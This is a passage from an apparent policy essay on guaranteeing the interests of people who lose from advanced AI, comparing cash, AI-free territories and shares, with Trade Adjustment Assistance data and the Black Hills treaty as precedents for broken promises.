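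If the authority believes whatever it hears, every village has a reason to claim 8, and a plan that could have benefited everyone fails. Offering each village a choice between cash and a place in the AI-free territory avoids this. A village that hates AI recovers its full 8 by moving. A village that would lose only 2 takes the cash, because moving would mean giving up AI-designed medicine. People can therefore reveal how much they mind AI by choosing between jurisdictions, much as Tiebout's families reveal what they want from a school by choosing where to live. In this example, the offer is affordable as long as each place in the territory costs less than 10.

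People in the same village can want different things, though. A village that would lose 8 per person on average may include a nurse who would welcome the machines, and she loses if the council picks the territory for everyone. Letting each person choose seems fairer, but it can destroy something they share. Suppose a community has 100 members. It is worth 0.1 per member to 59 of them, or 10 each. The other 41 value it half as much, or 5 each. A company then offers 6 to anyone who leaves. The 41 accept and gain 1 each. With only 59 people left, the community is worth 5.9 to each of them, so they take the 6 as well and end up 4 worse off than before. The 100 members have a combined net loss of 195, even though each accepted the offer freely.

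Money is also a poor substitute for rank. If the authority restored a displaced surgeon's standing by making her richer than her neighbours, the neighbours would lose standing and could ask for compensation themselves.

### What American workers got back

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a United States program dating from 1974, was meant to compensate workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for training and help in finding work, and supported workers' incomes while they trained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*.

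Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 to measure how much people lost as imports from China grew, and how much the government gave back. The table shows the estimated effect of each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

| Item | Change in dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries, per working-age adult | −549 |
| All government transfers, per resident | +58 |
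| Medical benefits, per resident | +18 |
| Social Security retirement benefits, per resident | +10 |
| Disability benefits, per resident | +8 |
| Unemployment benefits, per resident | +3 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, per resident | +0.23 |

Some of the smaller figures are imprecise, and the first row is per adult while the others are per resident. Only about half of residents work, so $58 per resident is about $113 per worker, still at most about a fifth of the lost wages. Most of that money went to people because they were ill, old or disabled, and the one programme designed to compensate people for losses from trade added 23 cents per resident.

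Part of the reason is that the programme covered too few kinds of losers. Autor and colleagues found that wages outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8 percent for each $1,000 of imports, because laid-off factory workers needed other jobs and had less to spend locally. A waitress who earns less in tips after the furniture factory closes has lost from trade too, even though imports don't compete with her work. Advanced AI would similarly hurt many people whose own work was never automated.

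Economists also disagree about the size of the damage. AEI's *You Autor Know* describes a re-estimate that found effects 21 percent smaller for the main period of Chinese competition and 63 percent smaller for the years before it. Another study found an effect a third larger. These researchers had decades of official job statistics, much more evidence than an arbitrator would have when putting a figure on the end of village life.

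Compensation also has a cost, because the taxes that fund it discourage some useful activity. Autor and colleagues use a typical estimate of 40 cents lost for each dollar raised. At that rate, paying back $549 would cost the economy about $769. In the village example, 50 in tax-funded payments would cost 70, which is more than the 60 the enthusiasts gain, so the plan would fail even if everyone reported their losses honestly.

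Trade Adjustment Assistance seems to have helped the people it reached. They earned about $50,000 more over ten years than people who did not use it, according to *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, who is campaigning to renew the programme. Such help matters because displaced workers may earn less for years after they lose a job, as Hyman notes in a study of the programme.

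But in 2015 Congress set a date for closing the programme, and no new groups of workers have been eligible since July 1, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The U.S. Department of Labor said at the time that this would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year, including some whose claims it had already certified but who lost their jobs too late to qualify. By March 2026 nearly 200,000 workers had petitions waiting. Sánchez introduced a bill that month to restart the programme for seven years, and LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in a House committee in September.

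### Money, territory or shares

People who would lose from advanced AI could ask for a regular payment, a place of their own, or a share of what AI will produce.

| Guarantee | Whom it suits | What it leaves out | How a stronger party could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | People who lose income | A way of life | Stop paying |
| Reserved territory | People who want to live differently | Members who would rather have the cash | Invade, or redraw the border |
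| Shares in future resources | People who fear falling behind | People who want nothing from the AI economy | Cancel, tax or dilute the shares |

Plan A's guarantee is mainly money. In the scenario, AI takes over most office work and the government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend" linked to the amount of computing power. *Introducing Plan A* says the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That would more than make up for the waitress's lost tips. It would do less for abstainers, who moved to an AI-free jurisdiction to keep their work. Receiving $1.6 million a year from machines would leave them little reason to do that work and make them dependent on whoever sends the money.

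A territory gives abstainers the life they want, but only if stronger neighbours leave it alone. A host government can reverse its policy quickly, as Próspera's investors found when Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022.

*Shares* let a group keep pace with the economy without taking part in it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies with shareholders around the world develop AGI, and that the shares be protected from government seizure. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares cash payments, free public services, national investment funds and giving people capital of their own. It notes that a government might limit how much of that capital people can sell. In July 2026, people argued about whether governments should do this.

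### Whether people may sell their share of space

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that the tradable claims to space in *AI 2040* would make inequality permanent, because people who happen to be rich when AGI arrives would buy up other people's galaxies. The critic otherwise admires the scenario and would count humanity lucky to get it, but thinks it treats a policy choice as inevitable.

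The critic worries about length of life. A second mansion adds little to the first, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. Someone who sold most of their claim would live for an extremely long time by today's standards but would still die far sooner than the buyer. The critic adds that the prospect of a permanent ranking encourages people to take what they can before AGI arrives, even by fighting safety measures that would delay their gains. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expresses a related fear, that AI could make present imbalances of power permanent even if a basic income ended poverty.

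The critic's precedent is Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union. The government gave ordinary Russians vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. To prevent a repeat, the critic suggests two rules, which could be combined:

- *Inalienable shares.* Nobody could sell their claim, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. American law already treats most pension rights this way, and bans the sale of organs.
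- *Staged allocation.* People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of space for a later competition or civic process. Mistakes in one round could then be put right in the next.

Some readers doubted that the rich could buy so much. UmamiCuboid pointed out that giving everyone on Earth a claim would flood the market, and that there may not be enough money for more than a small minority to sell. The arithmetic supports this. If the claims together were worth as much as everything people own today, each would sell for about $60,000, which is roughly the average wealth per person. A buyer with $100 billion could then afford about 1.7 million claims, or 0.02 percent of the total. At $1,000 a claim, the same buyer could get 100 million, so the danger is greatest if people sell before they have any idea what a galaxy is worth.

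The dividend also weakens the comparison with Russia. Many Russians sold their vouchers because they needed the money, whereas someone with $1.6 million a year can afford to wait. Ignorance would still be a problem, but a waiting period deals with that with fewer drawbacks than a permanent ban. Limiting how fast people can sell might also work. If they could sell only a tenth of their remaining share each century, someone who sold the maximum would still own about 35 percent of the original share after a thousand years.

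The critic accepts that a ban on sales would block trades that both sides want, but replies that the law also stops people from selling themselves into slavery. The critic thinks nearly everyone could find some use for a galaxy, if only to mine it and send the output home, but abstainers don't want to do that. By KH's estimate, a million abstainers would hold claims to about ten million galaxies, and they might gladly trade nearly all of them for farmland, a defended border and a promise of peace. A ban would take away their best bargaining chip. An exception for trades of this kind, perhaps with the approval of most members, would help them without letting one billionaire buy up galaxies from desperate people.

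Staged allocation has a different problem with abstainers. If later rounds are competitions, an AI-free group will lose every time to people with enhanced minds and superintelligent advisers. The critic accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment to stay fair. Equal shares or a lottery would be simpler.

Repeated rounds also give people a reason to copy themselves, since someone who made nine copies before the next round could collect ten shares. A single allocation to everyone now alive avoids this because later copies would receive nothing. The critic suggests counting all the copies as one person, which works well on the day of copying. But after a few centuries apart, the copies may have as little in common as distant cousins, and each could reasonably complain about getting a tenth of a share.

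Goldstein and Salib suggest that people could sell their claims, which would keep the benefits of trade, and that voters could later tax whoever ended up with too much. They expect markets to keep allocating goods efficiently, and they think democracies can commit to peaceful redistribution. But a reader of the critic's post replied that property is power. Once inequality passes a certain point, the rich can pay for laws that protect and increase their holdings, and the voters may never get to collect the tax.

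### Why a promise weakens as the power gap grows

Any promise to an AI-free group raises the same difficulty, which political scientists call a *commitment problem*. A stronger party may sincerely promise to leave the group alone and later find that it would gain by breaking the promise.

Suppose a country has signed a guarantee not to seize a neighbouring AI-free territory. The territory would be worth 10 to the country, but seizing it would bring losses of 100 from fighting, sanctions and damaged trust, so the country keeps its word. Each year, however, the territory becomes 5 percent more valuable as the country's technology creates new uses for land, and the losses from seizing it fall by 10 percent as the country's advantage grows. After ten years the country would gain 16 and lose 35 by seizing the territory. After fifteen the gain would slightly exceed the loss, and after twenty the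 country would gain 27 and lose 12. It would then have a reason to break the guarantee, even if its leaders were entirely honest when they signed it.

If the abstainers can foresee all this, they have a reason to refuse the deal and hold out for a worldwide ban while they still have some influence. The neighbour then loses too, so a stronger party can benefit from giving up its freedom to change its mind.

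Forethought applies something like Drexler's argument to a race to superintelligence. It argues that the total would be so vast that a guaranteed 80 percent of it is much better for America than an 80 percent chance of all of it. But this reason to share no longer applies once America has won, because it would then be choosing between keeping 80 percent and taking 100.

In *Introducing Plan A*, weaker countries agree to follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of AI's wealth. Alexander remarks that their agreement isn't strictly necessary, because no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI, but calls it "a nice gesture". A guarantee given on that basis lasts only as long as the two powers are willing to honour it.

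Abundance makes the problem less severe, because a neighbour with a billion galaxies would gain almost nothing by seizing one territory on Earth. This is probably the best hope for an AI-free jurisdiction, but it depends on nobody finding something there that they badly want.

### The Black Hills

In 1868, at Fort Laramie, the United States made a promise of this kind to the Sioux. It pledged to set apart the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota, for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". Giving up any of the land required the signatures of at least three-quarters of adult Sioux men, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980) recounts. Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* explains that this rule guarded against the government making a deal with a minority, as it had with the Cherokee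 some decades earlier. The Lakota, the western Sioux, were negotiating from a position of strength.

The promise lasted nine years. In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills, and miners poured in illegally. In 1876 federal commissioners obtained an "agreement" to give up the hills in exchange for food rations. About 10 percent of adult Sioux men signed it, according to PastPaperHero's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, but Congress still made it law in 1877.

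The three-quarters rule was good, and clearer than most of the safeguards in the proposals for dividing space. It failed because there was nobody stronger than the United States to enforce it. The only courts that could hear the case belonged to the United States, which had broken the treaty. North Dakota Studies' *The Treaties of Fort Laramie, 1851 & 1868* explains that when the Supreme Court called Indian tribes "domestic dependent nations" in 1831, the ruling also meant that their members were not citizens. So the Sioux could neither appeal to an outside judge nor vote against the politicians who took their land. Congress did not allow them to sue until 1920.

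In 1980 the Supreme Court finally ruled 8–1 that the United States owed the tribes compensation, and the award came to a little over $100 million. The tribes refused it, saying that the land had never been for sale and that taking the money would amount to selling it. Ross Swimmer, a former federal trustee for American Indians, said they wanted the Black Hills, not the money (PBS, 2011).

The untouched award has been earning interest ever since. Nauman's *Black Hills still not for sale* reports speculation that it now exceeds $1 billion, and Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts it above $2 billion, while noting that the Sioux are among the poorest people in the country. In 2025 the president of the Oglala Sioux opposed a journalist's request to make the exact figure public. The tribes still refuse the money even though it has grown at least tenfold,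 so there may be no sum they would accept. Some individual Sioux have wanted their share, and a South Dakota lawyer offered to represent them, against the wishes of the Rosebud tribe's president. Whoever speaks for an AI-free group would face similar disputes over whether to take a settlement.

Smaller remedies have returned some control over the land:

- In 2024 a Lakota nonprofit bought about 40 acres beside Bear Butte, a sacred site near the Black Hills (Fortune (2024) reported the purchase). The group had to pay for land that the treaty had once protected.
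- Under an agreement with the U.S. Forest Service, tribes help to look after sacred land without giving up any treaty rights, according to Brian Bull of the news site Buffalo's Fire.
- All nine tribes in South Dakota support a proposal to return federal land in the hills. Native News Online's *Black Hills Not for sale* describes it as being at an early stage. It would leave private property and the treaty claim itself alone. Meanwhile active mining claims cover about 17 percent of the Black Hills.

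One case cannot show how often strong countries break such promises, and treaties that everyone keeps attract less attention. The Sioux also faced a government that did not regard them as equals, and a future AI-free jurisdiction may not have that problem. But two details seem likely to matter again. The land became valuable for a reason largely unrelated to the 1868 bargain, as any territory might once a superintelligence starts looking for uses for it. The commissioners also got their signatures by offering food, and a jurisdiction that lives on its neighbour's dividend or buys all its medicine there could end up signing something similar. Abstainers who want a lasting territory should therefore probably be able to produce their own food and medicine.

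### Making a promise harder to break

Forethought supports its case for temporary arrangements with Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after nineteen years. It also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

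Letting terms expire makes sense for countries that expect to catch up, and for questions that nobody yet understands, such as how to use space. It is dangerous for a group that expects to fall behind. If a guarantee to abstainers expired after twenty years, they would have to renegotiate it when their bargaining position was at its weakest. American workers lost their assistance through this sort of clause, because it ended unless Congress renewed it. A safer rule would review the terms regularly but keep the old ones in force unless the protected group agreed to new ones. The Sioux had a rule much like that, but it was not enforced, so a guarantee would also need someone able to enforce it.

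It might help to link the weak group's rights to those of powerful people. If abstainers held the same kind of shares in AI companies as investors in New York and Shanghai, a government that cancelled the abstainers' shares would alarm the other shareholders. This works better for shares than for land, because the government could seize one territory without threatening anyone's portfolio. It fails if a few people no longer need investors. In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, one reader thought the head of an AI company would find it very hard to secretly reprogramme the company's AI to obey him, and would rather settle for being a trillionaire. Another replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by putting loyal people in key positions, and that a company's staff might go along.

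Promises from the companies themselves are weaker still. UmamiCuboid argues that no company can know it will have the power to keep a promise of good long-term treatment for AI models, and that broken promises could make people and AIs trust human promises less. The same is true of a company that promises land to people who want to live without its products.

A nightwatchman could enforce the stronger party's promises long after that party came to regret them. But if the abstainers' negotiators forgot to ask for water rights, it would also bind their descendants to that mistake, so the terms would need a way to change with the consent of the people they protect.

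Distance is the only remedy that becomes more secure over time. KH's settlers need others to keep the promise only until the expansion of the universe has carried their galaxy out of reach. After that, nobody can take the galaxy from them, however powerful the rest of humanity becomes, though they still have to trust the AI that enforces the ban. Abstainers who want to stay on Earth, near their families and their dead, would always have neighbours and would always depend on them to keep the promise.
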